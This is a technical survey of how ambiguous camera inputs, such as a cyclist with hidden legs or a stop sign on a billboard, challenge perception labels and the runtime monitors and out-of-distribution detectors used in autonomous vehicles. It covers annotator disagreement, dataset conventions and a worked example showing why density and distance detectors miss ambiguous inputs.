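# Ambiguous inputs to machine perception and the limits of runtime monitors in autonomous systems

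## Runtime monitors for perception and what counts as an ambiguous input

Self-driving cars, drones and robots rely on machine perception, which is software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into descriptions of their surroundings, such as "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead". Most of this software now uses neural networks, which make mistakes that nobody can fully test for in advance. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the perception model during operation and raises an alarm when its output looks unreliable. Much of the research on monitors concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous input differs in that it supports more than one interpretation, and it can look ordinary.

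*Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a paper on how people label pedestrians in road images, discusses a person standing over a stationary bicycle at a traffic light, who is neither walking nor riding. One rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) uses a different rule for its street images. It labels someone next to a bicycle with both legs on the same side of it a "person", and someone relying on the bicycle for movement a "rider". A cyclist astride the frame with one foot down is therefore a pedestrian under the first rule and most likely a rider under the second. If a parked car hides the person's legs, neither rule can determine the label from the image.

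Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera does the sensing and delivers a frame. In the understanding stage a network finds the region of the frame that contains the person and computes a raw score for every label it has. The softmax function then turns the raw scores x into numbers between zero and one that sum to one:

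softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "pedestrian", 1.8 for "rider" and −3.0 for "car". The softmax probabilities are then about 0.55, 0.45 and less than 0.01.

In a typical modular system, according to *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the perception software passes on only the most likely class of each object, with an estimate of its position and motion, so the 0.45 is lost. A forecasting module receives "pedestrian" and predicts how a pedestrian would move, and the planner chooses a path and a speed to suit. Some proposed systems would return a prediction set, here "pedestrian or rider", instead of a single class. The label can change what the car does. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an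 emergency braking system that stops for a pedestrian but only slows a little for a moving vehicle.

When Ivanovic and colleagues gave Trajectron++, a forecasting model of the time, a car labelled as a pedestrian, its predictions became much more uncertain, which can make the self-driving vehicle's planned path change without warning. They also found that the most likely class of 2.1% of tracked objects in a large driving dataset from Lyft changed during observation. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another. These figures date from 2021, and there appears to be no newer count of this kind. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes cars and robot arms that increasingly plan on learned representations, which are long vectors of numbers without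 an explicit list of objects. Such a system may have no label that an engineer can inspect to find out whether it took a person for a pedestrian or a rider.

### What a monitor can observe

A runtime monitor receives some of the data that passes along this chain, computes a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that engineers set beforehand. In most studies the monitor only raises the alarm, and somebody else has to decide what the vehicle does about it. The usual responses are to hand control to the driver or to brake. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may not be safe on a highway. Some papers call the monitor a supervisor, guard or safety monitor, and older engineering literature also uses the term "safety bag".

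A perception monitor cannot compare the network's output with the truth, because no instrument measures whether something is a pedestrian. Simpler machines can be checked more directly. A factory robot that must not hit anyone can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, treat the lack of ground truth in operation as what sets perception apart from other things engineers monitor. Without it, a monitor cannot detect a missed object or a wrong label directly. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement with another sensor, a violation of known physics, a prediction that changes implausibly from frame to frame, or something unusual in the network's own computation. The monitor also has to be quick. At ten frames per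 second, the rate in Cheng and colleagues' example, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames, so it travels about seven metres before a monitor that needs five frames raises an alarm.

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by the point at which they take their data. A monitor on the input examines the image before the network processes it, for instance by comparing its brightness with that of the training images. This is a good way to catch a faulty camera or fog, but the picture of the person with the bicycle is a sharp daylight image of a street, so such a monitor would find nothing wrong with it. A monitor on the internal activations compares the values computed by the network's hidden layers with the patterns from training. Whether the bicycle picture stands out there is an open question, since the training images will have contained many pedestrians and riders.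 A monitor on the output can read the softmax probabilities, which show the split between 0.55 and 0.45, or it can follow the label over successive frames.

Other sensors are of limited help in choosing between "pedestrian" and "rider", which is mostly a semantic task. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a solid object of about the right size stands where the network put the person. Ferreira and colleagues consider such cross-checks very powerful for tasks with a geometrical component, but they judge that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

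Engineers also build some monitors into the model itself. One popular technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The repeated runs take time, which is scarce on a moving vehicle.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose classifying monitors instead by the danger they guard against. Their test case is an aircraft that locates the runway by camera during landing.

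- An operational design domain monitor checks that the system is working in the conditions for which its makers designed it. For the landing aircraft that includes a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and no more than 10 degrees of roll.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images that differ from the training images.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model has failed on the image, however familiar the image may be.

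The middle entry needs a definition because most of the literature on monitors relies on it. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same statistical distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data represent it poorly. The boundary is not clear-cut, and Cheng and colleagues remark that the field defines the concept ambiguously. It also does not separate safe inputs from dangerous ones, since models process some OOD inputs correctly and fail on some in-distribution ones. Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for monitors that examine only the input and its accompanying data. That would move most published OOD detectors, which read activations or outputs, into the out-of-model-scope group. The text below follows the wider and more common usage, which counts all of these as OOD detectors.

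Researchers usually compare monitors by AUC-ROC, the area under the curve that plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen problem input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC-ROC doesn't show how a monitor performs at a particular threshold, which matters on the road. At ten frames per second, a threshold that lets 95% of normal frames pass produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. AUC-ROC also depends on which problem inputs the testers include. A monitor could score 0.95 on foggy images and 0.5 on ambiguous ones, and testers who left out the ambiguous images would see only the 0.95.

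### Class ambiguity

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the clearest definition of an ambiguous input. Let x be an observable input, and let P(c|x) be the probability that x belongs to class c in the distribution from which the true labels come. True ambiguity then means that at least two classes have a probability above zero for the same x. This report uses "class ambiguity" to mean what Weiss and colleagues call true ambiguity.

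P in this definition is how often each class is correct across all the occasions on which the camera would record exactly the same image, not the softmax output of a network. If the person in the picture with the hidden legs is standing beside the bicycle on 60% of those occasions and astride it on 40%, then under the Cityscapes rule P(person|x) is 0.6 and P(rider|x) is 0.4. The picture doesn't show which is the case, so even an ideal expert or classifier can do no better than to answer "person" every time and be wrong on 40% of the occasions. In general, the lowest possible error rate on an input x is 1 − max P(c|x), with the maximum taken over the classes c. If the parked car moves away and reveals the legs, the rule determines the label and the ambiguity is gone. Ambiguity depends on the image and the labelling rules, but not on the model.

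Taken literally, the definition includes even an image with label probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. In practice the degree of ambiguity matters, and the usual measure is entropy, −Σ P(c|x) log₂ P(c|x), which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over the labels. An even split between two labels gives 1 bit, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 gives 0.97 bits, and a split of 0.98 to 0.02 gives 0.14 bits. A monitor does not have access to P, so it computes the predictive entropy by applying the same formula to the model's softmax probabilities.

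It is unclear how well softmax probabilities can stand in for P. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a probability between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. In 2026, Dario and colleagues still listed excessive confidence in wrong predictions among the known faults of deep networks.

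The mismatch between the two sets of probabilities reflects two sorts of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training, and more or better data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more training data, because the input lacks the information needed to settle the question. For example, more street images will not show what is behind the parked car, but a second camera at a different angle or the next frame might. "Aleatoric" therefore always means irreducible given a particular input.

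Weiss and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant of a kind rare in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic. The system can pass the image to a human expert, who is not confused by the implant, and the expert's label can be used in the next round of training. If the image does not contain enough information to decide, an expert cannot decide either. The useful output is then a calibrated probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests.

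Several other kinds of input cause trouble for a classifier and are easy to confuse with class-ambiguous inputs, partly because papers have called some of them "ambiguous".

An OOD input may have one clear label. Hodge and colleagues mention a rare traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images. A driver who knows the sign recognizes it immediately, so P(c|x) is 1 for that sign and 0 for every other class, and the difficulty is entirely due to the model.

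An invalid input has no correct label, so P(c|x) is zero for every class the system knows. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues put animals into a leftover category that the Cityscapes benchmark does not score, so a network trained on the scored classes has no correct label for the dog.

A mislabelled input has a correct label, but the dataset records a different one. If an annotator marks a woman walking along the pavement as a rider, P(rider|x) is still zero, and correcting the label removes the error. Relabelling can't resolve the case of the person behind the parked car, because "rider" and "person" are both defensible labels.

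Ambiguous inputs are hardest in practice to distinguish from inputs near a model's decision boundary, where its answer flips from one class to another. The model is uncertain there, and its predictive entropy is high. But the boundary depends on the model, and a badly trained one may place it among inputs that any person would find easy. To check how often high entropy and ambiguity coincide, Weiss and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took the 300 images with the highest entropy. From these they picked by hand the 18 that seemed most ambiguous, and only a few of the 18 were clearly so. The rest included images that hardly showed a digit and legible digits that the classifier was still uncertain about. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models. Still,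 the result suggests that a low-confidence answer doesn't always mean the input is ambiguous.

Class ambiguity also fits awkwardly into the framework of Dario and colleagues. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and they call this definition "purely theoretical" because applying it would require the true label of every possible input. Even knowing the true labels would not place an ambiguous input inside or outside the scope. A model that answers "person" to the picture with the hidden legs is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, although the picture is identical each time. A perfect monitor could report at most that the model has a 40% chance of being wrong.

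### Contextual ambiguity

Now suppose the car passes a billboard advertisement with a stop sign printed on it. The image is clear, and a detector labels it "stop sign" with high confidence. A human passenger sees at once that it is only a picture and that nobody has to stop. This is contextual ambiguity, in which the object is recognisable but the system's labels don't determine what it means for the task.

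The definition of class ambiguity does not cover the billboard, because P(c|x) is 1 for a single class under either of two labelling rules. Cordts and colleagues define a traffic sign as a sign that a state or city authority has installed to inform road users, and they put permanently mounted commercial signs in the leftover category "static". By that rule, the billboard has exactly one correct label, which is not "traffic sign". If a dataset instead counts anything with the right shape and lettering as a stop sign, the only correct label is "stop sign".

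The same notation describes this case if we add a variable m for what the object means to the driver, here "obey" or "ignore". In the billboard image, P(ignore|x) is 1 because the poster's frame and the rest of the advertisement are visible. But the planner receives the label c instead of x, and P(m|c) is spread over both values, since drivers must obey most things that look like stop signs and may ignore a few. The image contains the deciding information, but the network loses it when it reduces the image to a label. With the person behind the parked car, that information never reached the camera. A better reading of the same image can therefore resolve the billboard case in principle, while the hidden legs require another image, another sensor or a decision that is acceptable under both labels.

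The line between the two is not always sharp. A stop sign leaning against a fence beside half-finished roadworks might leave a careful human driver unsure whether it applies, and in that case P(m|x) is spread out too. Contextual ambiguity depends on the labels a system uses, and a richer set ("stop sign, in force" and "stop sign, depicted") would remove some of it but not all.

"Semantic ambiguity" has no settled definition that covers all these cases. Weiss and colleagues note that other papers call an input ambiguous when the model has low confidence in it, when the label is wrong or when no label applies. Ferreira and colleagues, who find no common naming convention for these threats, use "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unusual attributes or in unusual surroundings, such as an overturned truck. Researchers working on language-model monitors use "semantic anomaly" for a scene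 in which an unusual combination of familiar objects misleads the system, as with the billboard. From here on, semantic ambiguity means uncertainty about what an input means for the task, as opposed to noise or unfamiliar appearance. It includes both class and contextual ambiguity.

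## Where ambiguity comes from in road scenes and in their labels

A label can be unclear because a parked car hides someone's legs, or because a labeling rule about feet on the ground doesn't settle the case. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes perception as a triangle, which helps to distinguish such cases. Its corners are the real situation, the sensor data, and the concept, which is the definition of a class such as "pedestrian" together with the attributes that matter for driving. Sensors turn the situation into data, and an algorithm interprets the data in terms of the concept. The concept also needs semantics, a mapping that determines which real-world things count as instances of it.

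Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty in perception algorithms trained on labelled examples. Ambiguity arises when people interpret a concept differently, a situation hides the state of interest, or a sensor records too little of it. All three problems carry over into the labels, where human annotators also make accidental mistakes. The remaining factors are poor coverage of situations in the training data, uncertainty about what the model has learned, and a mismatch between training and operation. Czarnecki and Salay point to out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for that mismatch, but these detectors don't address vague concepts or situations that hide the state of interest.

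### Missing information

Distance, darkness, bad weather, blur and occlusion all reduce the information in a camera image. *Ambiguous Annotations* includes a picture of a figure so indistinct that nobody could tell from that image alone whether it is a person. Following the figure through a video might make this clear, but public datasets usually don't include the extra footage.

Nobody can directly measure how many interpretations a scene allows, so Czarnecki's 2019 slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, suggest surrogates such as range, occlusion level, illumination and crowding. These are useful but rough. For example, a pedestrian who is 60% hidden may be unmistakable if the head and shoulders show, while a cyclist who is 10% hidden may be ambiguous if the feet are hidden.

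Ambiguity depends on the sensor as well as the scene. A higher-resolution camera puts more pixels on a distant figure, which can remove the ambiguity, but it can't capture what is hidden behind a parked car.

### Class definitions that meet at an arbitrary line

Czarnecki and Salay's example of a concept defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. The difficulty is then deciding who counts as a rider. The rule about one foot on the ground gives annotators something visible to check, and *Ambiguous Annotations* uses six pictures to illustrate how well it works. In two, the feet are clearly visible and the rule works. In the others, the deciding foot is barely visible, or the picture doesn't show whether the person is on a vehicle at all.

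A labelling guide could add a rule, for instance that anyone whose legs are not both visible counts as a pedestrian. *Ambiguous Annotations* warns that no finite set of rules covers every case and that annotators forget rules when the guide gets long. Such a rule can also increase agreement between annotators without reducing the ambiguity, because the picture still won't show what the person is doing.

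*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) used smaller questions to recheck the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Eleven people were asked whether each object was a real human, and eleven were asked what the person was doing. The probability that the object is a pedestrian is the share who answered "real human" multiplied by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". If 90% see a human and half choose one of those three activities, the result is 0.45. Asking only "Is the object a pedestrian?" was cheaper but introduced several hundred errors, measured against reference labels that came from the two-question method. The smaller questions still leave a cyclist waiting at a traffic light ambiguous, because the cyclist could be "standing" or "riding".

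Labels can differ on many class boundaries besides the one between pedestrians and riders. KITTI has separate classes for cars and vans, and when Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated it for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), some vehicles received two boxes because one annotator had marked a car and another a van. In *Automatic Image Annotation for Mapped Features Detection* (2024), Noizet, Xu and Bonnifait wanted a detector for the poles on a city map, which include lamp posts and traffic signs but not bollards. However, the networks they used for automatic labelling had learned to classify bollards as poles.

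Some class definitions can't be applied to a single frame. *CVPR19 Tracking and Detection Challenge* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2019) puts a person who stands still for the whole sequence in a different class from a moving pedestrian. One sequence lasts 17 seconds, so someone who stands still throughout it and walks off a second later is a "static person", although a longer recording would have changed the label.

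### Depictions and reflections

Posters, mannequins and reflections look like people because they reproduce much of what a camera records of a person. *MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) lists reflections in mirrors or windows and objects that closely resemble people among the intrinsically ambiguous cases on which even humans may disagree.

The triangle separates two problems here. With a mannequin in a shop window, the situation contains no person, and the only issue is whether the camera can reveal that. With a reflection, there is a real person, but the detector places them behind the glass because the light reflected off it. If the image clearly shows that the figure is a poster or a reflection, a labelling rule can settle the class. The 2019 tracking rules do this with a separate label for reflections, and Penquitt and colleagues do it with the word "real" in their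 question about humans. If the image doesn't show it, the problem is again missing information. For signs on billboards, the image mostly does make this clear, and the difficulty lies in the context.

### What happened when ambiguous people were removed

*Ambiguous Annotations* tested in 2024 whether a pedestrian detector does better without ambiguous examples. The data came from EuroCity Persons, a large pedestrian-detection benchmark. The measure of ambiguity starts from the question whether an object is a human being, to which annotators can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". With n answers in total, the ambiguity α is

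α = 1 − (1 − n_can't tell / n) · |2 · n_yes / (n_yes + n_no) − 1|

and α is 1 if everyone answers "can't tell". Nine "yes" and one "no" give an ambiguity of 0.2, seven and three give 0.6, and an even split gives 1. EuroCity Persons records only one final label per object, so the experiment did not use real votes. A separate model predicted how annotators would have answered.

The experiment compared a detector trained on all the data with one trained without the objects that had an ambiguity score of 0.65 or more. If nobody answers "can't tell", that threshold removes objects for which between about a third and two thirds of the answers are "yes". Both detectors were Cascade R-CNNs with the same lightweight backbone, trained for 50 epochs, which took about four days on one graphics card. The experiment tested them on the benchmark's public validation set, either complete or without the objects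 whose ambiguity was above 0.65 or 0.5.

The detector trained on the pruned data had the better log-average miss rate except on heavily occluded people. This score combines missed pedestrians with false detections per image. Its precision and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also improved. Recall fell slightly in every test, and most on the occluded subset, which contains people more than 40 pixels tall and 40 to 80% hidden. Inspection of the errors suggested that ambiguous training examples had led to false detections. Removing ambiguous objects from the test set improved every score for both detectors, as expected from an easier test.

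Pruning at 0.65 worsens detection of occluded people because it removes many of the examples from which a detector could learn what a half-hidden pedestrian looks like. Ambiguity and occlusion are correlated in this dataset, and objects more than 80% hidden were most common at an ambiguity of about 0.79. This is a poor trade for a car, because missing a person behind a parked van is usually worse than braking for a bin. The F1 score doesn't reflect that difference because it weights precision and recall equally.

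The experiment also provides little evidence about pedestrians and riders. Everyone would agree that a cyclist with one foot down is human, so the cyclist's ambiguity score would be close to zero and pruning would keep the example. *Ambiguous Annotations* recommends pruning only after inspecting what would be lost, and leaves other classes, detectors and measures of ambiguity to future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the pruning experiment with a newer detector.

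### How dataset conventions hide ambiguity

The most common convention is to give each object a single label. An object that six of eleven annotators called a pedestrian then gets the same label as one that all eleven called a pedestrian, and most datasets don't keep the individual votes.

Other conventions take doubtful objects out of the scoring. KITTI has "don't care" regions, in which the original annotators left objects unlabelled. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) searched 1,497 KITTI images that had 896 original pedestrian labels and found another 683 people who had no label. Half of them were in "don't care" regions. Only 272 remained when the team required a pedestrian probability of at least 0.8 instead of 0.5, so annotators were divided to some degree on about 60% of the missing pedestrians. Many of these were very small in the image.

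The 2019 tracking rules put "people-like objects whose exact classification is ambiguous" in a group with static people and artificial representations of humans. Static people alone account for 345,439 of the 2.26 million boxes, or 15%. A tracker earns no reward for finding objects in this group and no penalty for missing them. This is fair to the competitors, since nobody can say what the right answer would be, but it means the final score doesn't measure how a tracker handles such cases.

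Noizet and colleagues hid spots with doubtful pole labels from their detector by covering them with black squares before training. They labelled poles with three automatic methods, one based on the map and two on networks that segment camera images and lidar data, and in their example accepted a pole only if all three agreed. Keeping the remaining candidates as poles would have added false labels, but deleting their labels would have taught the detector that any real poles among them were background.

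The same dilemma may have affected the pedestrian experiment. If the experiment removed people by deleting their boxes but leaving their pixels in the images, the detector would learn to ignore similar figures, and that alone would raise precision and lower recall.

Many of the poles under the black squares were probably not ambiguous to a human. On 939 hand-labelled images, the image-based method found 85% of the true poles, the map-based method found 40%, and the lidar-based method found 26%. Much of the disagreement came from the methods' weaknesses, but the masking treats it the same way as real ambiguity.

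Newer datasets still filter out ambiguous cases. Two experts review each case in *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, and its makers remove those that remain ambiguous rather than force a label on them. Penquitt and colleagues collected votes in 2026 specifically to preserve ambiguity, but they kept only objects with a majority above 0.5 when comparing with the original labels. They attribute the drop from 4,667 to 4,074 cars in the Cityscapes validation images to this filter.

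### How often annotators disagree

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) distinguishes accuracy (whether a label matches a known truth) from consistency (whether different annotators would choose the same label). It still counts disagreement as an error that makes a dataset less reliable. That is reasonable when the disagreement comes from carelessness or vague instructions, but not when both labels are defensible, as they are for the person behind the parked car.

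Repeated labelling can separate accidental errors from disagreement caused by the image or the class definition. Suppose each annotator accidentally picks the wrong class for 5% of objects, independently of the others. Out of eleven annotators, five or more would then mislabel the same object only about once in 9,000 objects. A large vote therefore removes most accidental errors, but a split caused by the image or the definition should recur with a new group of annotators.

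In 2026 Penquitt and colleagues collected at least eleven votes per object for KITTI, Cityscapes and two datasets of everyday photographs. Two or more classes tied for the highest probability in 42 of 69,478 Cityscapes boxes (0.06%) and 30 of 65,711 KITTI boxes (0.05%). Counting only ties understates ambiguity, because eleven votes divided between two classes can't tie, so even a six-to-five split is left out. About 8% of the Cityscapes boxes and half of the KITTI boxes ended up with more than eleven votes, because the team sought more answers for doubtful objects or merged duplicate boxes. Counting all of these boxes as ambiguous would overstate ambiguity, so the share of objects with a substantial split remains uncertain.

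The votes may also overstate agreement. Annotators saw a proposed class first, and people tend to accept a proposal when they are unsure. In a check on Cityscapes, the proposed class received 6.1 percentage points more support than it did without a proposal, and a statistical correction reduced the difference only to 5.5 points. KITTI showed no such bias.

Judgements by three experts on a random sample of the same objects provide a better test of whether the disagreement is real. Where the experts' averaged judgement was "maybe", the proposed class had a mean probability of 0.45 in Cityscapes and 0.42 in KITTI, based on the crowd's votes. Where they found the class clearly correct, the means were 0.81 and 0.74. The earlier study of KITTI pedestrians found a similar mean of 0.48 for "maybe". On average, the crowd was divided where experts were unsure, which carelessness would not explain.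 But individual objects varied widely around these means, and classes that the experts rejected still had a probability of 0.25 to 0.29, so the votes also contain some noise.

Some labels are plain mistakes about the class, which is a separate problem from ambiguity. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the original Cityscapes labels and 3.4% of the original KITTI labels have the wrong class, with margins of about two percentage points. The rates for their new labels were 3.9% and 3.5%, which are not significantly different from the originals.

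Disagreement is much more frequent when annotators judge what a car should do. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, three annotators listed all acceptable combinations of speed and steering for each of 1,768 scenes. Their lists differed in 380 scenes (21.5%). Unlike the tie rate, this figure includes small differences, such as one extra acceptable action on one list. *CoLT-Drive* attributes the lower agreement on road hazards to genuine ambiguity, for example about whether the car should slow down for an object it could pass. This is closer to contextual ambiguity than to class ambiguity. There appear to be no comparable recent figures for drones or mobile robots.

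### Consequences for runtime monitors

Suppose a test set contains 100 pictures like the one with the hidden legs, 60 of people standing beside the bicycle and 40 of people astride it. The detector outputs "person" and the monitor raises an alarm every time. If the labels record what each person was actually doing, a standard test counts 40 of the alarms as correct and 60 as false. If the labelling guide assigns everyone with hidden legs to "person", all 100 alarms count as false, and a monitor that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score.

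Ignore regions keep ambiguous pictures from affecting the score, and pruning or masking removes them from the test. Engineers who use such data to set an alarm threshold are therefore setting it for clear cases. They can't learn from the test how often the monitor will react to ambiguous cases on the road.

A monitor that learns from examples of detector errors has the same difficulty during training, because near-identical images are labeled "error" in one case and "no error" in another. Training on distributions of labels might help, but it requires the individual annotators' votes, which most datasets do not keep.

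An engineer can't tell from a detector's average precision, the standard benchmark score, whether its probabilities will be split where people disagree. Penquitt and colleagues compared the probabilities of six detectors with the distribution of human votes, using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Across their datasets, this distance had practically no correlation with average precision (r = −0.02).

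## Why detectors of unusual inputs let ambiguous ones pass

OOD detectors raise an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. A picture of a person whose legs are behind a parked car is not unusual, because street datasets contain many partly hidden people. Most OOD detectors score an input by its density, by its distance from the training data, or by how well a second network can reconstruct it. A picture with two possible labels can look normal on all three measures.

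### How the detectors compute a score

To build a density detector, engineers fit a statistical model to the training data. The model gives every input x a density p(x), which is high where training examples crowd together and low where they are sparse. The monitor computes the density of each new frame and raises an alarm if that density is below a threshold. Some detectors model raw pixels, while others model features, the numbers that a network computes from the image just before it scores the labels. A Gaussian mixture model describes the distribution of the features as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the distribution of training features into a standard bell curve. It calculates the density of a new input from where the input lands on that curve and how much the transformation stretches the space around it.

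A distance detector measures how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features normally vary:

D²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the feature vector of the input, μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class averages. The detector subtracts each class average from the input's features. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. The detector raises an alarm if the smallest squared distance is above a threshold. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. Other distance detectors use the distance to the nearest individual training images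 instead.

A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses the image x into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction x̂, on the training images. The code is too short to store every possible image accurately, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training data, and it should reconstruct an image without those regularities poorly. A parked car and the upper half of a person are both familiar, so the autoencoder should reconstruct the picture with the hidden legs well.

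### What the scores leave out

Whether an input is ambiguous depends on P(c|x), the probability of each class given the input. The density is related to it as follows:

p(x) = Σ_c P(c) p(x|c)  and  P(c|x) = P(c) p(x|c) / p(x)

The density is the sum of the contributions of all the classes, and P(c|x) is the share that comes from class c. A density detector treats a density of 0.2 the same whether it comes entirely from "person" or half from "person" and half from "rider".

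The two quantities can also change independently. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in p(x) while the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Their example is a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. For that model, a pedestrian under a street lamp is an unusual input but has one clear label. The person behind the parked car is a common input with two possible labels.

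An autoencoder doesn't use labels at all, so its error cannot contain P(c|x). The Mahalanobis detector comes closer, because engineers use the labels to calculate the class averages. Suppose two classes a and b are equally common and their features follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. Then

ln [P(a|x) / P(b|x)] = (D_b² − D_a²) / 2

where D_a and D_b are the distances to the two class averages. The label probabilities depend on the difference between the two squared distances, but the detector keeps only the smaller one. An input at distance 1 from both "person" and "rider" is a 50/50 case. An input at distance 1 from "person" and 5 from "rider" is a person with a probability above 99.99%. Both get a score of 1.

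### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the input is a single number and there are two equally common classes, one normally distributed around −1 and the other around +1. We can then calculate everything exactly, first for a standard deviation of 1 and then for 0.3.

| Standard deviation | Input | Density | Standard deviations to nearest class centre | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
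| 1 | 0 (midpoint) | 0.242 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 (class centre) | 0.226 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | −2 | 0.123 | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.065 | 1.5 | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 0 (midpoint) | 0.005 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −1 (class centre) | 0.665 | 0 | above 99.99% |
| 0.3 | −1.94 | 0.005 | 3.1 | above 99.99% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint, 0, is as ambiguous as an input can be, yet it has the highest density of any input. A density threshold high enough to flag it would therefore flag every other input too. As the threshold rises, a density detector flags −2.5 long before it flags 0, although the class of −2.5 is almost certain. The Mahalanobis detector does slightly better, because it ranks the midpoint as less normal than a class centre. But it gives 0 and −2 the same score, and about 16% of all ordinary inputs are further from their nearest centre than the midpoint is.

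With a standard deviation of 0.3, the classes hardly overlap, and the density at the midpoint between them is about 130 times lower than at a class centre. Both detectors flag the midpoint because it is rare. An input at −1.94 has almost the same density although its class is certain, so an engineer can't tell from the alarm whether an input is ambiguous.

Ambiguity is also much rarer when the standard deviation is 0.3 than when it is 1. At 1, the more likely class has a probability below 60% for about one input in ten. At 0.3, this happens for about one input in 5,300. If engineers set the density threshold to flag 5% of all inputs in the 0.3 case, only about one alarm in 260 would be for such an input.

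An out-of-distribution detector misses an ambiguous input when similar inputs are common in the training data, or when the classes overlap in the features that the detector measures. It can catch ambiguous inputs that are rare and fall in a gap between well-separated classes.

It is hard to say in advance which case applies to a real network. Training pushes the features of different classes apart, as in the case with narrow distributions. But if the training set contains many people with hidden legs, some labelled "person" and some "rider", the network has nothing to separate them by. Their features will tend to end up in the same region, and the detector will learn that this region is normal. Removing doubtful cases from a dataset, as *nuReasoning* does, may therefore make such cases easier for an OOD detector to flag. This prediction comes from the example and would need to be checked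 on images, as in the test of sixteen monitors described below.

Detectors can also miss inputs that were rare in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, since the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. A Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC-ROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In the same way, a detector can miss a rare ambiguous picture whose features resemble those of clear ones.

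### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

The dog experiment is part of a more general argument by Li and colleagues. They hold that an OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Detectors built on an ordinary classifier instead measure whether the input's features are far from those in training, or whether the classifier's output is uncertain among its known labels. Neither is the same as being OOD, and training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes its own classes from everything else.

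To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, the team trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that is given the features of both familiar and OOD images along with the correct answers, an advantage no real detector has. If even the oracle can't separate some of the images, the features lack the necessary information, and no score based on them will help. The features came from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the oracle made errors on the harder OOD images with every network's features.

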